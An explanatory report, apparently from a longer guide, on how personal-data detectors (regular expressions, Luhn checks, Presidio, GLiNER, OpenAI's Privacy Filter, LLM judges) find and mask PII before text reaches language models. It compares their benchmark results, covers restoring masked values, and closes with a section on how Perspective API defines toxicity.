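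The table gives F1 scores on descriptions of one person. GPT-4o was a leading model when the researchers ran the tests in early 2025, and Qwen2.5-7B is small enough to run on a company's own hardware.

| Task | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find all the PII | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.97 |
| Pick out what the question needs | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.95 |
| Pick it out from a list of the PII | 0.84 | 0.77 | Not tested |

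Both models were fairly good at finding personal data but much worse at judging which of it the question needed. Better prompting raised GPT-4o's score on that task to 0.72. On 200 especially long or dense samples, its best score was 0.46, while people scored 0.90.

Part of the gap comes from how the test works. The models had to find the PII and choose among it in one step, while the human participants had marked all of it before they chose. It is probably fairer to compare people with the models when they had a list of the PII, which shrinks GPT-4o's gap from 0.32 to 0.11. A company could get some of the same benefit by running an ordinary PII detector first and asking a model to judge only what it found.

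If the shop sends a message to an outside model to find out which details to remove, it has already disclosed them. A small model on the shop's own computers avoids this, but Qwen2.5-7B made far more mistakes than GPT-4o without the list. Newer small models may do better.

Shen and colleagues also measured how much masking reduces the usefulness of answers. When they masked all the personal data in 200 descriptions, GPT-4o's answers scored 0.52 for usefulness, where 1 is the score for an unmasked text. Masking only the details not needed to answer the question raised the score to 0.89 and still hid 83% of the data. Selective masking could hide about that much at most, because answering the questions in the main test sets takes roughly 16% to 25% of the details.

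A filter with a perfect score on this benchmark could still leak personal data, because it keeps any detail needed to answer the question, even if the person asking has no right to the answer. For example, if a customer asks a shop's assistant where their neighbour's new sofa is being delivered, the filter would leave in the neighbour's address.

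## How is personal data detected?

A detector for personally identifiable information (PII) marks spans, which are stretches of text with a start, an end and a category. A filter can then keep or remove each span, for example by taking a phone number out of a complaint and leaving the rest readable. Detectors for prompt injection and toxicity usually give one label to a whole text, because the software will either block the text or let it through.

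Hsu and Berlin give the example "My credit card number is 4111 1111 1111 1111", where the correct span is only the 16 digits. A shorter span leaves part of the number exposed, and a longer one removes words the assistant may need.

### Patterns and checksums

Card numbers, email addresses and many other identifiers have a regular format, so a regular expression can find them. A pattern for card numbers might match any 16 digits, with or without spaces. It would also match the furniture shop's order numbers if they had 16 digits.

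Card numbers offer a further test because their last digit depends on the others. The Luhn check, which an IBM scientist designed to catch typing errors, works like this:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit.
2. If a doubled digit is greater than 9, subtract 9.
3. Add up all the digits, both doubled and undoubled.
4. The number passes if the total is a multiple of 10.

The number in Hsu and Berlin's example is also in Visa Acceptance's *Test Payment Details*, a list of card numbers for trying out payment software. Doubling every second digit from the right changes the 4 to 8 and seven of the 1s to 2s. The other eight 1s stay the same:

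$$8 + (7 \times 2) + (8 \times 1) = 30$$

The total is a multiple of 10, so the number passes.

*SurrogateShield* (Jathanna, 2026) describes a program that runs on the user's computer and replaces personal data before a message goes to an outside model. Jathanna writes that the Luhn check "eliminates" false positives from serial numbers and tracking codes, but it can remove only about nine in ten. A number passes if its Luhn sum is a multiple of 10, and for any first 15 digits, exactly one of the ten possible last digits achieves this, so one in ten random 16-digit numbers passes. If a shop numbers its orders consecutively with 16 digits, about 100 of every 1,000 order numbers will pass the check.

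Detectors can also check whether the first digits and the length match a real card network, as the security vendor Nightfall does. This rules out many random numbers, but it wouldn't help a shop whose order numbers all start with 4, as Visa's do. Nightfall's *Why a Credit Card Number Was Not Detected* lists invalid test numbers as the most common cause of reported misses. According to Microsoft's *Credit card number*, the detector in its Purview compliance product ignores even valid numbers if banks reserve them for testing, so a buyer who tried it with 4111 1111 1111 1111 might wrongly conclude that it was broken.

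A checksum can also make a detector miss real personal data. The Luhn check fails whenever a single digit is wrong, so if a customer mistypes one digit of a card number, a detector that requires a valid checksum could let the other 15 through. Hsu and Berlin's detector flags anything the text presents as a card number, and they leave the checksum to a later step.

### Names, context words and Presidio

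Personal names have no fixed format, and "Jordan" could be a customer or a country. Named-entity recognition uses a model trained on labelled text to identify the names of people, places and organisations from the surrounding words. In Jathanna's tests, pattern matching alone would have missed at least one piece of personal data in 68% of queries.

Presidio, an open-source toolkit from Microsoft, combines patterns with named-entity recognition. The consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) reports that its teams have used it in companies with strict rules on sharing data with language models. Microsoft's *Presidio Analyzer API Reference* includes the program's code, which handles a text in four steps:

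1. A language-processing model, spaCy by default, splits the text into tokens, finds their dictionary forms and marks names.
2. A set of recognisers, some based on patterns and others on models, searches for different kinds of PII. Each one returns spans with a category and a score.
3. A context step raises the score of a span if certain words appear nearby.
4. The program removes duplicates, spans that score below the threshold and any values on the operator's list of exceptions, such as the shop's own phone number.

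Microsoft's *Example 6* shows how the context step works for US ZIP codes. Almost any five-digit number fits the pattern, so the recogniser gives each match a score of only 0.01. If "zip" appears nearby, as in "My zip code is 90210", Presidio adds 0.35, then raises the total to the minimum of 0.4. The context can also come from outside the text, such as a database column called "zip".

Presidio's default threshold is 0, however, so it returns every five-digit number whether or not "zip" is nearby. An operator who sets the threshold at 0.3 would get only the matches with supporting context. That still wouldn't solve the shop's problem with order numbers, because Presidio gives a card number that passes the Luhn check the maximum score of 1.0. Context words can only raise scores, so the word "order" in front of the number doesn't lower it.

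Two recognisers may mark overlapping spans. Microsoft's *Presidio Anonymizer* sets out what happens when the software replaces them:

| Overlap | Example | What Presidio replaces |
|---|---|---|
| Same span | A number marked as a phone number (0.7) and a social security number (0.6) | The span with the higher score, so it becomes a phone number |
| One inside the other | "Inigo" and "Inigo Montoya" | The longer span, even if its score is lower |
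| Partial overlap | "George Washington" and "Washington Square Park" | Both, with a person tag followed by a location tag |

In uncertain cases, these rules remove more text, which is sensible if a leak would do more harm than a missing word. SurrogateShield avoids overlaps by running its detectors one after another and hiding each marked span from the next detector. It looks for nine-digit bank routing numbers before five-digit ZIP codes, because a ZIP pattern could otherwise match part of a routing number.

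### Choosing categories at run time

Most named-entity models can find only the categories they were trained on. GLiNER, a family of small models, lets the operator supply category names along with each text. The furniture shop could ask for "person", "loyalty card number" and "door entry code" without training anything.

GLiNER turns each candidate span $s$ and each category name $c$ into a vector, then compares the two:

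$$\text{score}(s, c) = \sigma(v_s \cdot v_c)$$

The dot product $v_s \cdot v_c$ is large when the two vectors point in similar directions, and $\sigma$ converts it to a score between 0 and 1. The model assigns the category to the span if the score crosses the threshold. Because the model has learned to match many kinds of category names with many kinds of spans, it can often handle a category that was not in its training data. The result depends on how the category name is worded, so "door entry code" may work better than "access info".

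This flexibility makes every check more expensive. As Hsu and Berlin point out, popular versions process the category names again with each text. Forty names of three tokens each add 120 tokens, four times the length of a 30-token chat message. GLiNER2, a later version, also accepts a description of each category, which adds still more. (A variant called GLiNER Guard processes the names once and stores the results.)

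Hsu and Berlin's own detector, which has 141 million parameters, looks only for their 12 kinds of identifier. It uses two classifiers that share one encoder. One predicts which kinds appear anywhere in the text, and the other scores every token for every kind. The detector keeps a span only if the whole-text classifier has also found that kind. This removes many false alarms, because recognising that a message contains a passport number is easier than marking exactly where it is. The token classifier can then use a lower threshold and find more of the real identifiers.

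### OpenAI's Privacy Filter

*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) describes a free model that can run on a laptop or in a web browser. The model has 1.5 billion parameters but uses only about 50 million for each token. Each of its eight layers contains 128 small networks, called experts, and uses four of them for each token.

The model began as a text generator. OpenAI replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that labels every token in a single pass, and let the model use the words after each token as well as those before it. Each layer can use information from up to 128 tokens on either side of a token. Information can travel further by passing through the model's eight layers, but no more than 8 × 128 = 1,024 tokens in either direction. The model accepts texts of up to 128,000 tokens, but a clue on the first page of a long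 report can't affect how it labels a number on the tenth.

The model looks for eight categories: people's names, addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. For the first six, the information should relate to a private person. To mark exact spans, the model uses four tags per category, which label the beginning, inside or end of a span, or a span of a single token. One more tag, "outside", marks tokens that aren't personal data, which gives 8 × 4 + 1 = 33 tags.

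De Bourcy and colleagues use the sentence "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St." as an example. If each word is one token, the correct tags are:

| Token | Tag |
|---|---|
| Ben | Begin person |
| Morgan | End person |
| lives | Outside |
| at | Outside |
| 12 | Begin address |
| 3rd | Inside address |
| St. | End address |

If the sentence gave only the name "Ben", the right tag would be "single person".

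The model calculates a probability for each tag at each token. Picking the likeliest tag for every token separately can produce an impossible sequence. Suppose the probabilities for the name were:

| Token | Begin | End | Single | Outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ben | 0.50 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Morgan | 0 | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.45 |

Taken separately, the most likely labels are "begin" for Ben and "outside" for Morgan, but that pair starts a span without ending it. Among the valid pairs, "begin, end" has a probability of 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20, and "single, outside" has a probability of 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.18. The other valid pairs are less likely, so the best choice is to mark the full name.

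The Privacy Filter makes this choice for the whole text with a method called Viterbi decoding. Leaving aside small terms for the start and end, it finds the tag sequence $y$ with the highest total score:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{t} \big[ z_t(y_t) + a(y_{t-1}, y_t) \big]$$

Here $z_t(y_t)$ is the model's score for a tag at token $t$, and $a$ is a weight for moving from one tag to the next. This weight rules out impossible moves. The seven-token sentence has 33⁷, or about 43 billion, possible tag sequences. Viterbi decoding avoids checking them all by working from left to right and keeping only the best valid sequence that ends in each tag.

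Operators can adjust six settings that affect the weights in $a$. Increasing the penalty for staying outside a span makes the filter mark more text, which raises recall and lowers precision. These settings work much like a threshold. Changing the categories is harder. To add "door entry code", an operator has to train the model further on labelled examples, whereas GLiNER needs only the name.

### Asking a language model

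An LLM judge can follow looser instructions, such as "mark anything that could identify this customer". It might also detect a revealing combination of quasi-identifiers, such as a job title, a village and a rare illness. Because the judge replies in text, the software has to locate the characters its reply refers to. De Bourcy and colleagues, who used language models to label training data, asked for the answer in two formats, a list of character positions and a copy of the text with tags inserted.

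The shop discloses the customer's data as soon as it sends the text to an outside judge. Jathanna makes the same objection to cloud services that only detect PII. How serious this is depends on who receives the data. A shop that already keeps its email with a cloud provider discloses little more by using that provider's detector on the same terms, but using a new supplier gives the customer's data to another company.

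A local judge avoids the disclosure, but Jathanna estimates that it takes 1 to 10 seconds per query on consumer hardware, compared with an average of 26 milliseconds for SurrogateShield.

Developers can avoid most of this problem by using large models only to prepare the training data. Hsu and Berlin had OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini label about 1.12 million examples from 77 public datasets. OpenAI used a model from the same family to label public texts for the Privacy Filter. The small detectors trained on these labels can run on a company's own computers, so customers' messages don't have to leave them to be checked.

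### Removing or replacing the data

After a detector marks the spans, other software replaces them. The table shows the main options for "Ben Morgan lives at 12 3rd St. Call him at 123 456 7890."

| Method | What the assistant's model receives | Possible cost to the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Removal | "lives at . Call him at ." | The model has to guess what is missing |
| Masking | "\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\* lives at \*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*\* Call him at \*\*\*\*\*\*\*\*7890." | The model may not know what kind of data it was |
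| Typed placeholders | "[PERSON] lives at [ADDRESS] Call him at [PHONE]." | Two people can get the same tag |
| Realistic substitutes | "Paul Reed lives at 48 Elm St. Call him at 555 010 4477." | The model may rely on a false detail |

By default, Presidio replaces each piece of personal data with a tag for its type. Every person gets the same tag, so a model that reads "[PERSON] says [PERSON] broke the table" can't tell the customer from the courier. Numbered tags solve this. Presidio can also encrypt a value so that someone with the key can recover it, or replace it with a hash, a code calculated from the value. A plain hash is weak protection for a phone number, because a computer can hash all ten billion ten-digit numbers and look for a match.

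Replacing personal data with realistic substitutes keeps a sentence natural. Jathanna compared 1,123 altered queries with the originals using BERTScore, which measures how similar two texts are in meaning. Queries with substitutes scored 94.85%, compared with 81.59% for those with Presidio's placeholders. But Jathanna scored only the questions, not the answers. A customer who asks for pharmacies near an address in Arizona would get a useless answer if the substitute address were in Boston, even though the two questions are similar.

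SurrogateShield makes an exception for such requests and changes only the house number, by 2 to 8. The answer remains useful, but the model's provider learns which block the person asked about. If the message mentions certain sensitive topics, such as HIV or domestic violence, the program replaces the whole address.

Jathanna also argues that substitutes protect privacy better, because placeholders show an attacker where to look. When a language model tried to recover 196 original values, it recovered three from text with placeholders and none from text with substitutes, but that difference is too small to confirm that substitutes protect privacy better.

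Good substitutes for personal data can be hard to generate. In *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, Sadani and Kumar (2026) prompted a small language model for fake names using three fixed examples. The model returned "Alice Johnson", copied from one of the examples, for a Chinese, a Japanese and a German name. Reusing a name this way could merge three customers into one. Choosing examples in a matching language, and varying them, stopped most of this copying. Even then, the small model took an average of 41.2 seconds per document, compared with 1.6 seconds for a rule-based generator of fake data.

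The choice also matters if a company later uses its cleaned texts as training data. Sadani and Kumar trained named-entity models on 400 documents and tested them on 100 unaltered ones. The F1 was 0.96 after training on the original texts, 0.66 with rule-based fakes and zero with placeholders. The zero is unsurprising, because a model trained only on "[PERSON]" hasn't learned to recognise names like "Ben Morgan". It is also weak evidence of how well an assistant would answer questions.

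### Putting the real data back

An employee who asks for a letter to Ben Morgan needs his name in the reply, even if the model saw only "[PERSON]" or "Paul Reed". The software can keep a private table linking each replacement to the original and use it to restore the original data in the reply. SurrogateShield stores this table encrypted on the user's device. It also keeps two copies of the conversation, one with real data for the user and one with substitutes for the model. Without the second copy, the restored names would go to the model with the next message.

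Restoration is harder than search and replace because the model may shorten or alter a name. SurrogateShield first looks for the full substitute, then for parts of any name it hasn't found, and finally for close spellings. It doesn't search for parts of names it has already restored, because that could corrupt unrelated text. In Jathanna's example, searching for "Ashley" after restoring the substitute "Ashley Wise" could alter a mention of "Ashley County". Mistakes are easier to notice with placeholders than with substitute names, because a reader would probably notice "[PERSON]" at the top of a letter but could take a leftover "Paul Reed" for a real customer.

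For an agent, it also matters when the real values are restored. *BodhiPromptShield* (Ma, Wu and Yan, 2026) describes an agent that copies personal data into search queries, its memory and logs as it works. The paper's system gives the agent placeholders or other replacements and restores the real values only at an approved step. At the furniture shop, the assistant could plan a delivery using "[ADDRESS-1]", and only the courier's booking tool would receive the street and number.

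When Ma and colleagues restored the data during planning, 51.0% of the protected values were readable in the text released to the agent. Restoring the data only at the approved step cut this to 1.6%. The delay lowered helpfulness by 0.11 points on the 0-to-3 scale of PrivacyLens, a benchmark of agent tasks involving private information. For most businesses, the added privacy seems worth this loss. However, human reviewers could still infer between 24% and 53% of the protected facts from the rest of the text.

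A replacement method also can't protect a value that the detector misses. Sadani and Kumar used the Privacy Filter to find personal data in 100 synthetic documents, then compared replacing it with placeholders, rule-based fakes and a mixture that included fakes from the small language model. With all three methods, 24.9% of the real values remained in the text.

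## What do personal data detectors miss?

The real values left in Sadani and Kumar's documents were the ones the Privacy Filter had failed to mark. Several tests from 2026 show which kinds of personal data such detectors tend to miss, and why. Better training would fix many of these misses, but others come from disagreement about what counts as personal data, which training can't settle.

### Sensitive details and the average score

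*REDACT*, one of the broadest tests, covers 51 kinds of personal data in 25 languages. Vats, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) had a language model write its 13,427 emails, support tickets, chat transcripts and other texts containing invented personal data, then ran five detectors on 1,000 of them. They sorted the data into three tiers of sensitivity. The high tier includes religion, health, sexual orientation, criminal records and dates of birth. The middle tier contains direct identifiers such as names and card numbers, and the low tier contains quasi-identifiers such as job titles.

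| Detector | F1, all data | Recall, high tier |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER | 0.320 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.77 |

Presidio found 23% of the low-tier details but only 7% of the high-tier ones. The other four detectors had their highest recall on the high tier.

An F1 of 0.195 would put off most buyers, but a detector with a good F1 can also miss most of the high-tier details, such as diagnoses. F1 pools all the details, and fewer than three in ten of the texts contain any from the high tier. Suppose a test set has 950 ordinary details and 50 high-tier ones. A detector that finds 90% of the ordinary details and 7% of the high-tier ones has an overall recall of about 86%, even though it misses nearly all the high-tier details.

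Most of Presidio's recognisers look for names, places, dates and identifiers with a fixed format, and "allergic to penicillin" contains none of these. The two large language models found about three quarters of the high-tier details, so a better detector can fix much of this problem. The improvement in practice may be smaller, because synthetic texts tend to state sensitive facts plainly, as in "Religion: Catholic". The Privacy Filter's 0.57 also needs careful interpretation, because Vats and colleagues found that much of it came through the filter's broad labels for account and ID numbers, while religion remained difficult to detect.

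Presidio's overall score partly reflects the mix of languages, since only 40 of the 1,000 texts were in English. On six English datasets, Presidio's F1 scores were 0.27 to 0.44 in *OpenAI Privacy Filter* (Uppala, 2026), even with a stricter rule for what counted as a match.

The sensitivity labels are less reliable than the rest of the benchmark. Two people checked 510 details and agreed about the tier 90.5% of the time, but Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement by chance, was only 0.25. Kappa compares the observed agreement $p_o$ with the agreement expected by chance, $p_e$:

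$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Substituting 0.905 and 0.25 gives a $p_e$ of about 0.87, so the two people agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict. Disputed labels could easily explain a gap of a few points between tiers, but are very unlikely to explain the gap between 0.07 and 0.77.

### Two sets of scores for the Privacy Filter

When OpenAI released the Privacy Filter in April 2026, it advertised "frontier personal data detection capability". Uppala tested the filter on 32 datasets in 14 languages, without extra training. The table gives F1 scores for five of the English datasets, all synthetic. A detection counted only if it marked exactly the right characters.

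| Dataset | Privacy Filter | Presidio | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy (general) | 0.855 | 0.431 | 0.543 |
| Kiji (customer support) | 0.596 | 0.430 | 0.420 |
| Gretel (financial documents) | 0.554 | 0.388 | 0.576 |
| SPY (legal questions) | 0.453 | 0.285 | 0.587 |
| SPY (medical consultations) | 0.464 | 0.273 | 0.702 |

The filter was far ahead on AI4Privacy but well behind GPT-4o, by now an old model, on medical and legal text.

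In OpenAI's model card, de Bourcy and colleagues report higher scores on AI4Privacy: 0.926, or 0.942 after further corrections to the labels. Before calculating either score, they left out kinds of data that don't fit the filter's eight categories and used rules to clean up the labels. For the higher score, they also had GPT-5.4 review passages that the filter had flagged but the dataset had not labelled, and excluded about 10,000 that it judged to be personal data with a missing label. Human reviewers checked 100 of these decisions and agreed with all of them, so the corrections are probably sound. But the review covered only the filter's apparent false alarms, so it could raise the score but not lower it.

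De Bourcy and colleagues also found a low score on SPY, which they attribute to its labels. SPY counts a detail as personal data only if it belongs to the author of the text. If a patient mentions a sister's phone number, flagging it counts as an error, though most privacy officers would want it flagged. The labels can't explain the whole gap between the filter and GPT-4o, because both were scored against the same ones. On the medical texts, 32% of what the filter flagged was correct, compared with about 56% for GPT-4o (calculated from its F1 and recall). GPT-4o also found more of the labelled details, 95% compared with the filter's 82%.

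Further training closed most of the gap. When de Bourcy and colleagues trained the filter on 1% of SPY's training data, its token-level F1 rose from 0.545 to 0.879, and with 10% it reached 0.962. The quick gain suggests that the filter could already find most of the details and mainly had to learn which ones count as personal data in SPY. A company could likewise train the filter to follow its own privacy policy. In Uppala's tests, XLM-RoBERTa, an older and smaller model, needed about 500 labelled examples to outperform the filter without further training on AI4Privacy. On customer support messages in French, German and Spanish, it needed 100.

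### Why synthetic data flatters detectors

Researchers rely on synthetic text because they can seldom publish real messages containing personal data. A program or language model inserts fake values into invented sentences, often with a phrase labeling each value. De Bourcy and colleagues measured how much these phrases help detectors, using about 1,200 short examples of each kind.

| Position of the clue | Example | Recall, all data | Recall, phone numbers |
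|---|---|---|---|
| Before the value | "This is my home landline number: 442 222 47571" | 86% | 92% |
| After the value | "442 222 47571 is my home landline number" | 71% | 57% |
| No clue | "442 222 47571" | 58% | 32% |

A test set made mostly of sentences like the first will therefore give a much better impression than one full of bare numbers.

Synthetic labels can also reward guessing, because the program that inserts a passport number labels it even if the sentence never mentions a passport. Hsu and Berlin made stricter labels for AI4Privacy and searched its texts for words that name the category, such as "passport". These words appeared in 54% of the texts marked in both sets of labels, but in 0.24% of those marked only in the original set. Their detector's recall on social security numbers was 92% under the stricter labels and 24% under the original ones, with no change in its output.

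Most of these datasets also contain a lot of personal data. *REDACT* averages 24 personal details per text, so it can't show how often a detector would interrupt ordinary conversation. Hsu and Berlin dealt with this by setting their thresholds on 100,000 real chatbot conversations, allowing at most one false alarm per thousand in each category. Any company with its own logs could do something similar.

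Some synthetic data is hard for detectors, however. Sadani and Kumar ran the Privacy Filter on 100 synthetic tax forms, payslips and other business documents that came with the filter's own software, and its F1 was only 0.587. A good synthetic score mainly shows that a detector can handle text like the test set. Vats and colleagues do not report how closely results on their synthetic texts correlate with results on real ones, because public collections of real personal data cover far fewer languages and subjects. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that activation probes built on sparse autoencoders carried over from synthetic to real data much better than other probes. Two detectors with equal scores on synthetic data may therefore perform quite differently on a company's own traffic.

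### Untidy and partial mentions

People often type to assistants without punctuation or capital letters and make many mistakes. *Mind the Gap* (Zafar and Nowaczyk, 2026) compared three detectors on 100 tidy English texts and 560 untidy ones, which included run-on sentences, abbreviations, typos and a mixture of languages. All the texts came from templates with fake values. Between the tidy and untidy texts, F1 fell from 0.755 to 0.691 for spaCy, from 0.818 to 0.762 for Presidio, and from 0.921 to 0.848 for Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model. These scores don't rank the three fairly, because each detector was scored only on the kinds of data it supports, and spaCy supports only names and places.

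Recall on individual kinds of data is more informative:

| Kind of data | Presidio, tidy | Presidio, untidy | Qwen, tidy | Qwen, untidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| IP address | 100% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Card number | 90% | 70% | 100% | 54% |
| Person's name | 97% | 95% | 73% | 78% |
| City or other place | 73% | 46% | 94% | 47% |

Presidio relies on spaCy to detect names and places, so the two have the same results in those rows. Both had trouble with cities, partly because the template software had invented names such as "Salaston" and "Kellieborough", which neither model could have learned from its training data. Real towns may be easier to detect.

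Zafar and Nowaczyk's estimate that Qwen leaves 21% of personal data exposed is probably too high, because they count a detail as missed if the model gives it the wrong label. Qwen often labelled card numbers as social security numbers and included the city in the street address. An operator who removes everything the model marks would still remove these details, but wrong labels do matter to one who blocks social security numbers and only logs card numbers. The scoring also counts a half-marked address as found, which lowers the estimate.

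Better detectors can handle most messy typing. On texts with typos, Qwen had an F1 of 0.87, compared with 0.66 for Presidio. Better detectors can also find most partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number. In *REDACT*, Presidio found 2% of these, GPT-4.1 78% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 84%.

*REDACT* also counts details that someone has already masked, such as "[NAME]", as personal data that detectors should flag, while OpenAI trained the Privacy Filter to ignore placeholders. Both choices are reasonable, since an auditor may want to know where a document once contained a name, but a filter has nothing left to remove. Because the definitions differ, a detector that follows one policy perfectly will score poorly on a test based on the other.

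### Details spread over several messages

In a chat, the words that show what a piece of personal data is are often in someone else's message. For example, the furniture shop's assistant asks which number the courier should call, and the customer types only the digits. If the software scans each message separately, the detector receives a bare number, and the Privacy Filter found only 32% of bare phone numbers. Giving the detector the previous few messages should help more than switching to a different detector.

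Detectors can also miss personal data when the context that identifies it is far away in the conversation. De Bourcy and colleagues tested conversations in which a user says that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number and reveals the number much later. The filter's recall fell as the distance grew. They suspect that its training data contained too few examples of this kind. More training could correct that, but the filter still couldn't use context more than 1,024 tokens away in either direction.

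*PII-TRACE* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for detecting personal data in multi-turn conversations, where the context matters. Hsu and Berlin cite it as evidence that detectors that score well elsewhere can still flag a lot of harmless traffic. Zhang and colleagues also built a detector, PII-Tracer. Like the Privacy Filter, it is a text generator converted to label every token.

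Quasi-identifiers can add up over a conversation, even if a detector classifies every message correctly. *CAMP* (2026) describes software that keeps a list of everything a user has disclosed in a session and, after each message, estimates how revealing the combination is. When the estimate crosses a threshold, the software replaces the details throughout the conversation history.

This protects later requests, because an application usually resends the earlier turns to the model with each new message. It can't recall copies that the model's provider has already received. The paper tests the method on only four synthetic conversations, so the evidence is still thin. Better software can keep track of combinations, but someone still has to decide how revealing a combination must be before it counts. How revealing it is depends on how many people share it. Knowing someone's employer and village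 might narrow the search to one person or to several hundred.

### Names and addresses outside English

Uppala reports that the Privacy Filter performs very poorly in some non-Latin scripts, but the script can't be the main reason. The filter's F1 for names was 0.04 in Persian and 0.03 in Ukrainian, and it was nearly as low in Italian (0.05) and Portuguese (0.07), which use the Latin alphabet. De Bourcy and colleagues report 0.92 for Italian and 0.93 for Portuguese on synthetic personal data.

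The type of text is a more likely explanation. Uppala's scores come from news and encyclopedia text, where many of the names presumably belong to public figures, and OpenAI designed the filter to mark only private people. GLiNER, which Uppala used to find people's names without that restriction, scored 0.75 on the English part of the same dataset, compared with 0.40 for the filter. Some of the filter's apparent misses may therefore be names it was designed to leave unmarked.

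Detectors still miss more personal data in some languages than in others. In OpenAI's tests on synthetic text, the filter's recall was 94% to 97% in six Western European languages, but 80% (Hausa) to 93% (Portuguese) in 13 others. In Sadani and Kumar's business documents, addresses in languages other than English were the largest source of misses. Hsu and Berlin's detector found every card, social security and tax number that both sets of labels marked in English text, but only 65% of those in Hindi and Telugu text.

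Better training data should fix most of these misses, because people rarely disagree about whether a piece of Hindi text is an address. *Enhancing the De-identification of Personally Identifiable Information in Educational Data* reports that a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini was consistently accurate across cultural backgrounds and genders. That result comes from educational text, so a shop in Hyderabad should still test a detector on its own customers' names.

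### Public figures and invented people

A detector that flags every name will remove the prime minister's name from a question about politics. De Bourcy and colleagues report that the Privacy Filter can mistakenly remove public entities and places, but they don't give a rate. OpenAI has tuned an internal version to label public and private information separately, so that it can distinguish a head of state's official residence from a private home.

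More knowledge of the world would help a detector recognize the prime minister as a public figure, but it can't settle whether a local councillor is one, or whether the phone number of a one-person business is private. Hsu and Berlin's detector flags business phone numbers, while the Privacy Filter is meant to ignore them. The GDPR's definition of personal data makes no exception for famous people, so a company that follows it literally would want the names of both public figures and private individuals flagged.

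Detectors have even more trouble with fictional people. If a novelist asks an assistant to edit a chapter about "Ruth Adeyemi, a nurse from Leeds", the same words could describe a real nurse. A detector could learn to recognise Sherlock Holmes, but it can't tell from the text alone that a new character is invented. The benchmarks can't measure this error because the people in synthetic datasets are all invented and flagging them counts as correct, so a detector that flagged only real people would score close to zero.

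Restoring the names in the reply makes these false alarms less harmful, because the novelist gets the chapter back with Ruth's name in it, whether she is real or fictional.

### Identification without an identifier

A detector that looks for identifiers would miss the personal information in a customer's complaint that the delivery van couldn't get down the track to the lighthouse. The message contains no name, number or address, but anyone with a map could probably work out where the customer lives.

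Language models can infer private facts, such as a writer's age, location or gender, from ordinary text, quickly and on a large scale. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) presents a defence that reduced the accuracy of these guesses from about 50% to below 5%. The defence makes revealing words less specific and adds text that causes a model to refuse to guess. The added text does not stop a person, such as a curious employee, from reading the remaining clues, so the 5% figure applies only to guesses by models.

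A capable LLM judge could probably flag the lighthouse, so this is partly a detection problem. Deciding what to do about it is harder. Almost any specific remark narrows down who wrote it, so an operator who removed every clue would have little text left. The lighthouse is also the reason the delivery failed, and whether it should stay depends on what the request needs. Shen and colleagues found that even advanced language models have difficulty judging this.

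### Where simple tools still do well

A language model may be worse than a regular expression at finding identifiers with a fixed format. Presidio found every social security number and IP address in Zafar and Nowaczyk's texts, however untidy the surrounding words were, while Qwen missed or mislabelled some of both. Qwen also detected nothing in 14 of the 560 untidy texts because the software couldn't read its output, a failure that can't happen with a regular expression.

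Small detectors are also fast enough to check everything. On one graphics chip, Hsu and Berlin's model took 20 milliseconds to check a typical text, compared with 174 for the Privacy Filter, and used about a twentieth of the memory. Patterns need even less computing power, and both patterns and small detectors can run on a company's own computers.

Staff can also read a rule and see why it failed. Presidio missed some phone numbers because its patterns didn't allow for extensions at the end. An engineer could add a pattern for extensions, run it on old messages and know that email address detection hadn't changed. An engineer who retrained a model on the missed numbers couldn't be sure of that. Zafar and Nowaczyk warn that retraining can make a model worse at examples it used to get right, so they recommend testing those again after every update.

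Rules can still raise many false alarms when other text often has the same format as the personal data. About half of what Presidio flagged as dates of birth in the untidy texts was something else, including stray numbers such as "6574". Zafar and Nowaczyk propose running patterns, an encoder and a language model side by side and merging the results, so that personal data goes undetected only if all three miss it. The merged results would also include the false alarms of all three, unless the software could reject them.

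## What counts as toxic, and who decides?

Whether a message counts as toxic depends on a written definition and the people who apply it. Toxicity has no equivalent of the Luhn check, which can rule out most false card numbers. For most of the past decade, researchers most often used a definition from Jigsaw, a technology unit within Google's parent company.

### A comment that makes people leave

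In 2017 Jigsaw launched Perspective API, a free service that scores comments for toxicity. Nieman Lab reported that The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia were testing it. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make someone leave a discussion.

The people who labelled the training data worked from a looser rule. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, point out that the public definition requires both parts, while the labelling scheme accepted either one. A graphic account of a road accident might not be rude but could still make readers leave, so it could count as toxic under the labelling scheme but not the public definition.

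It is also unclear how often toxic comments drive people away. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from social media feeds reduced the time people spent there, and a study in which toxic Twitter conversations drew more replies than other conversations. The same comment can repel some readers and attract others, so whether it meets the definition depends on who is reading.

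### What a score of 0.7 means

Jigsaw's training data recorded how many people considered each comment toxic. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, 3 to 10 raters usually labelled each comment in one large dataset. If seven out of ten raters called a comment toxic, a model trained on the data might learn to give it 0.7. A score of 0.7 for a new comment is then a prediction that about 70% of people would call it toxic.

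The Perspective score estimates how many people would call a comment toxic, which is different from how bad the comment is. Nearly everyone might call a crude insult toxic, while only half of raters recognise a veiled threat. The insult would then score higher, though the threat is more serious. Researchers sometimes confuse the two. *SGM* (2025), which presents a method for making AI models less toxic, describes the Perspective score as "toxicity severity".

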